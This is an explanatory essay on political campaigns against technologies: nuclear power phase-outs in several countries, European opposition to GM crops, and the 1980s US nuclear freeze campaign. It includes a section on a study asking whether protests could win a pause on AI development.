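| Italy, 1987 | Repeal three rules that helped nuclear projects? | 72% to 81% yes | The last reactors closed by 1990 |
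| Italy, 2011 | Repeal the law that allowed new reactors? | 94% yes, on 55% turnout | The government gave up its plans |
| Switzerland, 2017 | Accept an energy law that banned new reactors? | 58.2% yes | Existing reactors may run while they are safe |
| Taiwan, 2018 | Repeal the legal deadline of 2025 for closing reactors? | 59.5% yes | The government closed them anyway |

Austrians voted against opening the plant by a margin of under 30,000 votes. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives a reason to vote against it even though many of them would otherwise have supported it. Kreisky lost but stayed in office, and he increased his majority the following year.

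The Swedish vote took place a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every option on the ballot would eventually end nuclear power. The Social Democrats backed a slow phase-out with more public ownership, which let them keep the support of both industrial unions and voters who disliked reactors. Both slower plans allowed Sweden to complete its planned fleet of twelve reactors, so the number in operation rose from six to twelve in the five years after the vote.

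Italy held referendums on nuclear power in 1987, about eighteen months after the Chernobyl accident, and in 2011, three months after Fukushima. The 1987 questions concerned local subsidies, the siting of plants and the state utility's involvement in reactors abroad, not whether to close any plant. Politicians treated the result as a verdict on the whole industry, which was easier because Italy had only a few reactors.

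In Taiwan, an election decided the nuclear phase-out. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) has opposed nuclear power since its foundation in 1986, while governments of the rival Kuomintang built all three of the island's plants, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026). The DPP won power in 2016 and wrote a 2025 deadline for ending nuclear power into law. Voters removed the deadline in a 2018 referendum, but the government let each reactor's 40-year licence expire, and the last reactor closed in May 2025.

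### France after the same accidents

France began a huge reactor-building programme in 1974, and by 1986 nuclear power produced about 70 per cent of its electricity. The programme also faced early protests. A demonstrator died at the Superphénix reactor site in 1977, and in 1981 the new Socialist president, François Mitterrand, cancelled a plant at Plogoff in Brittany after years of local resistance. But the rest of the programme continued. A single state-owned utility built the reactors, local inquiries could not stop them, and the main union in the industry strongly supported them.

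The electoral system also left opponents with less influence. France elects its parliament in single-member districts over two rounds, and the Greens won no seats until 1997, when they made an alliance with the Socialists. Through it they secured the closure of Superphénix. A similar pact before the 2012 elections led to a law that set a target of cutting nuclear power's share of electricity from about 75 to 50 per cent by 2025. Two reactors at Fessenheim closed in 2020, but the government had already postponed the target, and parliament repealed it in 2023.

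The French Greens won restrictions when a larger party needed their support. They could not win a phase-out, probably because the Socialists also depended on workers in the nuclear industry, and because replacing 70 per cent of a country's electricity is far harder than replacing a quarter.

### What the German phase-out cost

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), studied the closure of more than half of Germany's nuclear capacity after Fukushima. To estimate the effect of the closures, they used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to compare what happened with how other plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output.

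They then estimated the cost of the difference, including damage from pollution, at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version by Jarvis and colleagues in 2019 had put the cost higher, at about $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from deaths. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on an economics blog, quoted the 2019 version's figure of 1,100 additional deaths a year and concluded that the phase-out had killed thousands of people. Those numbers imply a value of roughly $7.6 million for each death, so the total depends heavily on the value assigned to a life as well as the number of deaths.

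German coal generation fell during the 2010s as wind and solar power grew quickly, but it would have fallen further if the reactors had stayed open. The common argument that coal cannot have replaced nuclear power because coal generation fell is therefore mistaken.

A better reply is that the estimates assume wind and solar would have grown just as fast without the phase-out. Defenders of the phase-out argue that closing reactors created the political commitment and the market for renewable energy. If that is even partly true, the estimates are too high. But Germany's main law supporting renewables dates from 2000, and renewables were already growing rapidly before Fukushima, so the 2011 closures can explain only some of the growth.

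The other main dispute is about accidents. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation supports them. If a severe accident in Germany would cost €300 billion, the closed reactors would have needed a 1 per cent chance of one every year to justify the phase-out, even at the low estimate of €3 billion a year. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for a combined 14,500 years or so, with two disasters on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. At that rate, eight reactors would together have about a 0.1 per cent chance each year. At the low estimate, the phase-out would break even only if an accident cost nearly €3 trillion, or if German reactors were about nine times as dangerous as the historical average.

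The estimates do not apply directly to the 2023 closures, when Germany had much more wind and solar power. They also measure the effects of closing reactors before coal plants. A government that closed coal plants first would have avoided most of the deaths, whatever it later did about nuclear power.

These harms caused little political trouble. Nobody can identify which deaths from lung or heart disease were due to the phase-out, so no group of victims could organise. The financial losses were also spread widely. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, describing the earlier version, noted that the closures raised electricity prices for consumers but increased profits for most producers, which gave much of the power industry a reason not to complain.

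### Reversals up to late 2026

In 1997, Sweden dropped its 2010 deadline for closing its nuclear reactors after failing to find enough replacement power. In 2010, its parliament voted by 174 to 172 to let utilities replace old reactors. Utilities still closed four reactors between 2015 and 2020, when electricity prices were low. Since January 2024, the law has allowed more than ten reactors and building on new sites.

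Belgium passed its exit law in 2003, while Green parties were in the government. The law limited the country's seven reactors to 40 years of operation each and banned new ones. The Greens lost most of their seats a few months later, but the law stayed in force for 22 years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, a Green energy minister agreed to keep two reactors running until 2035, and in May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. Two older reactors still closed that autumn. Their operator, Engie, had planned for closure and did not want to keep them running.

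Italy's Senate gave final approval to a nuclear law on 23 September 2026, as reported in ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026). The vote was 81 to 51, with 7 abstentions. The law gives the government twelve months to write the rules for building and running a nuclear plant. It does not authorise a plant or choose a site, according to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026).

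The Swiss parliament voted in June 2026 to lift the ban on new reactors. Opponents needed 50,000 signatures to force a referendum and collected more than 125,000, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss to vote on referendum against new nuclear power plants* (2026). The vote is due on 28 February 2027. The right-wing Swiss People's Party and the centre-right Radical-Liberals support lifting the ban, while the Greens, Social Democrats and Liberal Greens are opposed, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation*.

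Taiwan has gone furthest towards restarting a closed plant. Days before the last reactor shut down in May 2025, the opposition majority in the legislature extended the maximum working life of reactors from 40 to 60 years. In a referendum that August, 74 per cent of voters backed restarting the Maanshan plant, but the measure failed because turnout was too low. The state utility applied to restart the plant anyway in March 2026, and the regulator had finished reviewing the plan by September, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026).

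In a referendum in Taiwan on 28 November 2026, about 62 per cent of voters backed using nuclear power and ending the "nuclear-free homeland" policy, according to preliminary results in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). This time the yes votes easily passed the required quarter of the electorate. The KMT had argued that Taiwan needed reliable power for its semiconductor and AI industries.

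Public enthusiasm may be weaker than the margin suggests. The vote coincided with local elections, and ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026) quoted a political scientist who had seen almost no campaigning on the subject and thought the KMT had used it to bring out its own supporters. The referendum did not order a restart, and the cabinet still requires assured safety, a solution for nuclear waste and social consensus. The plant might run again in about two years.

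Germany has not reversed its phase-out law. In June 2026 former plant managers asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz of the CDU to restart reactors, citing a report by the consultancy Radiant Energy Group and the pro-nuclear group Nuklearia that up to 14 could run again. The managers admitted that the utilities had no interest in restarting them under current rules. The CDU had criticised the closures, but it governs with the SPD, which still supports them.

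### Why some phase-outs lasted

Support from the main opposition party helped a phase-out survive a change of government. Only one side backed Germany's 2002 law, and the other weakened it within a year of winning a majority. The CDU voted for the 2011 law, which survived three federal elections and an energy crisis before the last reactor closed. In Taiwan, only one party supported the phase-out, and the other began to dismantle it as soon as it controlled the legislature.

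Long deadlines made phase-outs easier to pass but also easier to abandon. Sweden set a deadline of thirty years and Belgium twenty-two, which left time for gas crises, climate targets and new governments to shift policy while most of the reactors were still running. Austria needed no phase-out period because its Zwentendorf plant had never produced electricity, so no region depended on it for power. Its parliament wrote the ban on nuclear power into constitutional law in 1999.

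Plant owners also influenced whether phase-outs were reversed. The German utilities sued over the 2011 law and won about €2.4 billion in compensation in 2021, after which they had little reason to fight for their old plants. They had also started dismantling the plants, and each year of dismantling makes a restart more expensive, so a phase-out becomes harder to undo even if voters come to regret it. Taiwan's utility, by contrast, is state-owned and applied for a restart within a year of the last closure.

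Repealing a nuclear ban is much easier than rebuilding a nuclear industry. Italy closed its last reactors by 1990, and a new one would still need rules, a site, an investor and perhaps another referendum. By the end of November 2026, Italy, Germany and Taiwan had not brought any power reactors back into operation.

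## Genetically modified crops in Europe

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops stopped them before most European farmers had planted any, whereas nuclear phase-outs closed reactors that had supplied electricity for decades. A GM crop carries genes that scientists have inserted in a laboratory, often from another species. European regulators judged the first GM crops safe. EU law still allows farmers to grow one of them, a maize that makes its own insecticide, but hardly anyone outside Spain and Portugal grows it.

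The world totals below come from *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018), a case study of how Europe and the United States received GM food. Spain had nearly all of the EU's GM crop area in these years.

| Year | World, hectares | Spain, hectares | Spain's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 39.9 million | about 25,000 | 0.06% |
| 2004 | 81.0 million | about 58,000 | 0.07% |
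| 2016 | 185.1 million | about 129,000 | 0.07% |

By 2023 Spain's area had fallen below 50,000 hectares, while the world total had passed 200 million.

### From the first soya shipments to the moratorium

On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Ministers had insisted for years that British beef was safe. Two weeks later the EU approved imports of a soya bean that Monsanto, an American seed and chemical company, had genetically modified to survive its weedkiller Roundup. The first shipments arrived that autumn, and Greenpeace activists met them at the ports. American grain handlers had mixed the GM beans with ordinary ones, and manufacturers put soya in more than half of all processed foods, so shoppers could not tell which of these foods contained GM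 beans.

BSE was a trigger event for the GM controversy, even though it had nothing to do with genetic engineering, because the authorities that had vouched for beef were now vouching for soya. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reviews earlier surveys and calls distrust of the institutions that produce and regulate GM food a compelling explanation for opposition to it. The cloning of Dolly the sheep, which Scottish scientists announced in February 1997, added to the unease about biotechnology.

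Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece, but only from 22 to 25 per cent in the Netherlands. Mohorčich cites research by George Gaskell which found that negative attitudes followed the amount of press coverage, whatever its tone.

Activists had developed their case before 1996. *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (Schurman and Munro, 2006) traces the movement to the United States in the 1970s, which counts against the popular idea that it grew out of European food culture.

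The EU's approval process gave opponents of GM crops several ways to block approvals. Since 1990, EU law had required special approval for any organism made by genetic engineering, however harmless the result, and any member state could object to an application. In early 1997 the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved a GM maize although most governments had objected. Austria and Luxembourg banned it within weeks, and 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against GM crops that April. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth supplied scientific papers and experts to sympathetic regulators in Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg. Those regulators then asked for more data on one application after another, and by late 1998 approvals had stopped.

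In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that rats fed an experimental GM potato had stunted growth and weaker immune systems. The institute suspended him within days. About twenty scientists publicly defended Pusztai in February 1999, and the affair became front-page news for weeks. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, reviewed the data that June and found the experiment too flawed to support any conclusion. No company was selling the potato, but by then many people had heard that the institute had silenced a scientist for reporting a danger.

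Other activists destroyed crops. In France, members of the farmers' union Confédération paysanne attacked stores of GM seed and experimental plants. In Britain, Greenpeace volunteers cut down a field of GM maize in July 1999, and a jury later acquitted them of criminal damage. Many attacks took place in secret because their purpose was to make trials too expensive. Guarding one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. Field trials in the EU fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though companies also had less reason to test crops they could not expect to sell.

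In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had adopted rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients. The five held 30 of the 87 votes among member governments, and 26 were enough to prevent an approval. The Commission could legally have approved crops itself once governments were deadlocked, but it chose not to. The resulting de facto moratorium lasted until May 2004, when the Commission approved imports of a GM sweetcorn after governments had again failed to agree.

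### How supermarkets closed the market

Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Within about a year, nearly every large European supermarket chain had followed. Tesco, Britain's largest, and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé all made the same promise in a single week of April 1999.

Schurman argues in *Fighting "frankenfoods"* that the structure of the food industry was a primary reason the movement succeeded. Seed companies sell to farmers, who sell to grain handlers, who sell to food manufacturers, who sell to supermarkets. Each depends on the next buyer, so a refusal by supermarkets passes back along the chain until farmers stop buying the seed. Activists could not have persuaded Monsanto to abandon its main product, but they only had to persuade supermarkets, which had nothing invested in it.

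British supermarkets were unusually easy to persuade. Mergers had left a few very large chains, which competed on the perceived quality of food and sold much of it under their own names. A scare about an ingredient therefore damaged the chain's own brand, and a rival could advertise that it had removed the ingredient.

Some invented but plausible figures illustrate how few customers it took to make dropping GM ingredients worthwhile for a supermarket chain. Suppose a chain sells £5 billion of food a year and keeps 25 per cent of that as gross profit. If 1 per cent of its sales move to a rival, it loses £12.5 million in gross profit. If non-GM ingredients cost an extra £10 million a year, switching to them costs less than losing those sales, even though 99 per cent of customers don't care enough to leave. Each chain that switches also puts more pressure on the rest, because worried shoppers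 have another place to go.

Substitutes were also cheap. Brazil had not yet legalised GM soya and could supply ordinary beans, and manufacturers could replace soya oil with sunflower or rapeseed oil. The first GM crops were designed to save farmers work and money, and shoppers received little of the saving, so they gave up nothing noticeable by avoiding GM food. *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (Bernauer, 2003) cites a 1999 calculation that even worldwide adoption would have cut the price of soya by 1.7 per cent and of maize by at most 4.9 per cent.

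In Britain, competing retailers gave in while Tony Blair's government still supported the technology. On the Continent, it is less clear whether retailers or governments moved first. Austria and Luxembourg had banned GM maize a year before Iceland's announcement, so supermarkets there reinforced a political shift that had already begun.

Animal feed is a useful test of this explanation. European farmers import around 30 million tonnes of soya products a year, most of them GM, because they cannot easily replace soya as a source of protein. Europe therefore relies heavily on GM crops grown in the Americas. EU law does not require a label on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed. Some British chains promised non-GM feed for their poultry anyway, but in 2013 Tesco, Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op dropped the promise, saying supplies had become too scarce. They lost few customers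 over it. Retailers continued to avoid GM products where substitutes were cheap and labels visible, but abandoned their promises on feed, where neither was true.

### Why the same campaign failed in the United States

British and American activists used similar arguments and tactics at the same time, but *Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) concludes that the British movement effectively closed its country's market for GM food while the American one had a negligible impact. According to *Reading Summaries (9)* (2017), a blog's summary of the article, the four largest British grocers made over 70 per cent of sales, against 27 per cent for the four largest in the United States. American supermarkets also worked with biotechnology companies and food manufacturers to resist labelling, and competed more on price and convenience.

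Bernauer and Meins (2003), in *Technological revolution meets policy and the market*, explain the contrast between Europe and the United States by how well campaigners and producers could organise in each. In Europe, public outrage strengthened the campaigners and split the producers, as food manufacturers and retailers abandoned the seed companies. In the United States, seed companies, farmers and food manufacturers stayed united, and federal agencies made the decisions, with little room for campaigners to influence them.

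Political structure also determined whether local restrictions spread. When a few European governments tightened their rules, the others had to choose between accepting stricter rules everywhere and letting the single market break up. Bernauer argues that they repeatedly chose stricter rules, a process he calls "ratcheting up". American states had far less power to act alone. Bernauer also rejects the common American charge that European farmers had brought about the restrictions to keep out competitors.

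The United States even had a trigger event that involved GM food directly. In 2000 campaigners found StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animal feed, in taco shells, and manufacturers recalled hundreds of products. Bernauer judged that the scandal had caused divisions in the pro-GM coalition but had not threatened it.

Americans' greater trust in regulators and companies probably explains some of the difference. But American campaigners won where they faced a few buyers who cared about their brands and could easily switch to non-GM ingredients. Restaurant chains told farmers they were worried about using GM potatoes in their French fries, and the GM potato disappeared from the market. Heinz and the baby-food company Gerber dropped GM ingredients in 1999. Consumers' trust in regulators was the same for potatoes as for soya, so industry structure seems to have mattered a good deal apart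 from trust.

### Labels, the WTO ruling and national opt-outs

In 2003 the EU adopted the rules that the five governments had demanded. Since April 2004 companies have had to trace GM ingredients through the supply chain and label any food in which GM material exceeds 0.9 per cent of an ingredient, even if processing has removed all the modified DNA. *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union* describes the resulting policy as a synthesis of two positions. Opponents obtained more transparency and public participation, while world trade rules backed supporters' claim that scientists could establish the risks.

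The labelling rules that ended the moratorium were meant to let shoppers choose whether to buy GM food, but supermarkets had already decided that a GM label would repel customers. They reformulated their products, and labelled GM food almost disappeared from the shelves, so most shoppers never had that choice. The rules therefore helped to preserve the moratorium's effect after it ended.

The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" in its approvals and that bans in six member states lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe, or whether the EU could require approval before sale.

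Three years earlier Bernauer had predicted that the WTO would probably uphold the EU's rules, and that a legal fight would achieve little in any case. The WTO instead ruled against the EU, but the ruling had little effect, as he had expected. The moratorium had already ended, the complaint did not cover the labelling law, and no ruling could oblige supermarkets to stock GM food. The Commission proposed lifting Austria's bans, but other governments repeatedly voted to keep them. Canada and Argentina settled, and the United States never imposed the trade sanctions it had threatened.

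In 2015 the EU stopped trying to make its members agree on GM crops and issued a directive that let each country ban the cultivation of an approved crop for reasons other than safety, such as land use or the effect on local farming. Seventeen countries opted out, as did Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia. Supporters hoped that countries would stop blocking crops for everyone else once they could refuse them at home, but the EU has approved no new GM crop for cultivation since. Monsanto had already announced in 2013 that it would withdraw most of its pending applications.

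### India and the Philippines

India widely adopted one GM crop and halted another. Its cotton farmers were losing much of their crop to bollworms. In 2001 officials found unapproved insect-resistant cotton growing on thousands of hectares in Gujarat, and farmers resisted attempts to destroy it. The following year the government approved Bt cotton, which is named after the soil bacterium that supplied its insecticide gene. Within about a decade Bt cotton covered more than 90 per cent of India's cotton area.

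Bt brinjal, an aubergine modified in the same way, passed the Indian regulator's review in October 2009. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, then held public meetings in seven cities, heard objections from several state governments, and in February 2010 imposed a moratorium until independent studies had established the crop's safety. India has never lifted it. Bangladesh approved the same crop in 2013, and farmers who grew it there in a randomised trial used much less pesticide and harvested more.

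Bt cotton and Bt brinjal used closely related genes, so the technology can't explain the different outcomes. Brinjal is a food, whereas cotton is grown mainly for fibre, but timing probably mattered more. Cotton farmers already had the seeds and would have lost money under a ban, while no Indian farmer yet depended on Bt brinjal.

Scientists modified Golden Rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, because vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial planting. Greenpeace, the farmers' network Masipag and others petitioned against it under a procedure that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. They did not have to show that the rice had harmed anyone. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals, citing a lack of scientific consensus, revoked the permits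 for Golden Rice and a Bt aubergine until the government could prove that they were safe.

### Estimates of what the restrictions cost

The largest estimates of harm concern crops that could save lives. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay to Golden Rice. Critics of the estimate reply that opponents of the crop did not cause most of the delay. Early versions contained little beta-carotene, and later ones yielded less than local varieties in field trials. Governments could also distribute vitamin A capsules in the meantime. The estimate is best read as the harm from not having the rice, only part of which opponents caused.

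Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Matin Qaim estimated in 2022 that growing existing GM crops more widely in Europe could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes a year, equal to 7.5 per cent of the EU's farming emissions. Most of the saving would come from higher yields, which would let farmers elsewhere clear less land. This saving depends on the debatable assumptions that European yields would rise as much as yields in places with worse pests, and that more productive farming spares forests instead of making it profitable to clear them.

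Opponents had some evidence for their environmental concerns. British government trials published in 2003 found fewer weeds and insects in fields of GM beet and oilseed rape than in conventional fields, because the weedkiller used on the GM crops worked so well. Opponents had much weaker evidence for their concerns about food safety. Zhang and Dafoe note that scientists agree GM food is safe to eat, yet only 19 per cent of Americans thought scientists understood its health effects very well.

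These estimates exclude crops that were never developed. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) states that EU requirements often raise the cost of developing a GM crop to several tens of millions of euros, which only large multinationals can afford. Many campaigners had opposed GM crops because they feared corporate control of food, but the rules they won made it harder for smaller developers to compete with the multinationals.

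### The EU's 2026 law on gene editing

Newer methods such as CRISPR can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from another species. Confédération paysanne and other groups went to court to bring such plants under the GM rules, and in 2018 the EU's Court of Justice agreed with them. The Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and Parliament and the member governments adopted them on 17 June 2026.

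The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and they are exempt from the GM rules once the developer has official confirmation of this. Category 2 plants have more complex changes. They still need authorisation, tracing and labels, and national governments may still ban their cultivation. Regnault-Roger and colleagues report that 92 per cent of recorded genome edits in plants are of the simplest kind, so many new crops could qualify for category 1.

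The law reverses the restrictions for one group of techniques, but opponents kept several of their earlier gains. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticide, the two traits that dominated the GM crops of the 1990s, cannot enter category 1. Organic farmers may not use edited plants of either category. Crops with genes from unrelated species, including Monsanto's original products, stay under the old rules.

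The law also weakens campaigners' pressure on retailers. Seed bags must identify category 1 plants, but food made from them needs no GM label, so campaigners will find it harder to show shoppers which products to avoid. Supermarkets could still require their suppliers to use other seeds. The industry is also more united this time. *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reported that 30 European farming and food organisations had welcomed the law, though its publisher, ISAAA, promotes crop biotechnology.

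The old rules still apply. The European Commission states that the law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, after the Commission has settled how developers must prove that a plant belongs in category 1. Opponents are contesting those details. In *Submission on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, Robinson and Antoniou (2026) told the Commission that the law's criteria for category 1 are inadequate. Patents are also disputed. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) confirms that companies may patent the plants, subject to safeguards meant to keep seeds affordable.

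### A study of GM protests and a pause on AI

In 2023 a researcher who had taken part in several AI protests used the European GM case to ask whether protests could lead the United States to pause AI development unilaterally within about five years. The researcher spent 70 to 80 hours reading about GM crops, surveyed six historians, and spent another 10 hours on research into protest movements.

The study concluded that a pause on AI was possible but would be hard to achieve. Like AI, GM crops were a new and profitable technology with powerful backers, yet Europe turned against them in about three years without a disaster caused by the crops themselves. Small protests were enough to attract attention, and the study found no demonstration against GM crops in the late 1990s with tens of thousands of people. The main obstacle to a pause on AI was a lack of political allies. Green parties were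 part of several European governments when those governments restricted GM crops, but no party in power supported a pause on AI.

According to the study, campaigns against companies were also unlikely to stop AI development, although such pressure has led some firms to withdraw particular products. AI developers were accepting large losses in pursuit of long-term goals, people used AI for too many purposes to boycott it, and many models were free. The point about losses may be weaker now that developers depend more on paying customers. The bigger difference is that GM ingredients were easier to replace than AI. A supermarket could switch from GM soya to ordinary soya without its customers tasting a difference, whereas a business that gave up AI would have to do without much of what AI does.

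The researcher was fairly confident about the history of GM crops but much less confident about its lessons for AI, because there was little research on AI protest groups. Governments had never treated GM crops as a race between great powers, and European countries could restrict them without an international treaty. The study also found that biotechnology companies had probably outspent AI companies on lobbying, though the researcher warned that this could change quickly. The study did not consider whether a pause in AI development would be a good idea. When a reader called Europe's GM rules a mistake, the researcher agreed that Europe had regulated the crops too heavily.

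## The campaign to freeze nuclear weapons in the 1980s

Opponents of the nuclear arms race had a harder task than opponents of GM crops because few Americans would have supported a halt to the US buildup while the Soviet Union continued its own. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign therefore asked both countries to stop together. It won nearly every public vote it contested in 1982, but the two governments never agreed to a freeze. AI campaigners now use it as a model because they also want to halt a race between rivals.

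### Forsberg's proposal

In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher studying for a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and new missiles and aircraft designed to deliver them. Each side would keep what it had, and reductions could follow.

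American peace groups were already calling for a moratorium on their own country's nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them in December 1979 that most Americans would agree if the halt applied to both sides. She told Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral" to involve people. Campaigns against a single bomber or missile had required the public to follow technical arguments, while a freeze took one sentence to explain. It was also hard to call supporters pro-Soviet when they wanted the Soviet Union to stop too.

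Forsberg's *Scientific American* article, *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, argued that a complete halt would also be easier to verify than a partial one. If a treaty allows each side 100 new missiles a year, inspectors have to count them all, but under a freeze a single new missile is a violation. Satellites could watch for new missiles and seismic sensors could detect underground tests. Warhead production was harder to check because it happened indoors, and the *Texas Observer* (1982) reported that experts disagreed about whether a freeze could cover it.

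### From town meetings to Congress

In November 1980 activists put the freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted, on the day Ronald Reagan won the presidency promising to rearm. His administration's talk of surviving a nuclear war then helped the movement. One defence official told a reporter that everyone would survive if there were enough shovels to dig shelters.

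By March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings had backed a freeze. On 12 June, nearly a million people marched in New York in what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. That autumn, ten states and 37 cities and counties voted on freeze measures. Roach and Tullos (1983) reported in *The Freeze Down South* that the measures passed in nine of the states and all but three of the localities, with more than 11 million votes in favour. The table gives five of the state results.

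| State | Yes vote | Effect if passed |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 74% | Advice to the federal government |
| New Jersey | 66% | Advice to the federal government |
| Rhode Island | 59% | Advice to the federal government |
| California | 52% | A letter from the governor |
| Arizona | 41% | A letter from the governor and an annual Peace Sunday |

These votes had no legal force over nuclear weapons. Even California's measure, a state statute, only required the governor to write to federal officials and members of Congress, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 12, Halting of Nuclear Weapon Production Imitative (1982)*. A county could hold up a nuclear power plant by refusing to plan an evacuation, but no state or county had the power to block missiles.

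Congress had a say over nuclear weapons because it paid for them. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. After the November elections, The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze* (1982) reported CBS polling in which 55 per cent of new House members favoured a freeze, compared with 49 per cent of incumbents. New members made up about a fifth of the House, so around half of all members were in favour.

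On 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, or 65 per cent of those voting. Amendments probably account for much of the extra support. One would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. Three weeks later the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. At least 82 members must have voted for both. In October the Republican-controlled Senate rejected the freeze by 58 to 40.

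Polls in 1983 found average support of 72 per cent for the freeze, and the Democrats put it in their 1984 platform. Reagan still won 49 states that November, including all nine that had voted for the freeze. A large majority supported it, but few voters cared enough about it for it to decide their choice of president. Support also fell well below half when pollsters suggested that the Soviet Union might cheat or end up stronger.

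### Whether the movement changed policy

The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on medium-range missiles in Europe in November 1981 and on long-range weapons in June 1982. The Soviet Union walked out of the medium-range talks in November 1983, when new American missiles arrived in West Germany, and the long-range talks lapsed soon afterwards. Both governments returned to negotiations in March 1985. In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, which went further than a freeze would have for this class of weapon.

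The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest can push a reluctant administration into arms talks by threatening its electoral prospects, strengthening its critics in Congress, or helping officials who already want to negotiate. Reagan's advisers took the freeze seriously. David Gergen, his communications director, recalled that many in the administration saw it as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Robert McFarlane, later national security adviser, told Wittner that he had chaired a group from several departments that sent officials around the country to argue against the freeze.

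Wittner also points to a change in Reagan's statements. In April 1982, a month after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

David Meyer gives a less flattering account in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), arguing that politicians absorbed the movement. Members of Congress turned its demand into a resolution they could support with little political risk, and activists moved from local organising to lobbying and elections. The administration softened its language and resumed talks, which made protest seem less urgent. Press coverage fell sharply after 1983, and in 1987 the campaign merged with an older peace group. At least 82 members voted for both the freeze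 and the MX, which supports Meyer's view. However, politicians would have had no reason to absorb the movement if it had not put them under pressure.

Others credit the INF Treaty to American rearmament, arguing that Soviet leaders gave up their SS-20 missiles because the United States by then had similar missiles to trade. The Soviet Union had already deployed hundreds of SS-20s that could reach Western Europe, and a freeze in 1982 would have left them in place while stopping the American missiles meant to match them. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called the freeze "a false answer" to the problems of nuclear weapons.

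The timing makes it unlikely that the American missiles produced the treaty by themselves. When they arrived in 1983, Soviet leaders left the talks. Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and faced the same missiles, but in February 1987 he stopped insisting that the United States also limit its research on missile defence, a demand that had blocked a separate deal. He could bargain for the missiles' removal, but the treaty also required a Soviet leader who wanted one.

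The same test weakens the strongest claims for the freeze campaign, which had faded by the time the treaty was signed. Reagan himself proposed the treaty's central idea, that both sides give up these missiles entirely, in November 1981. This was after huge protests in Western Europe but before the freeze had become a national issue in the United States. Many of his officials expected the Soviet Union to refuse.

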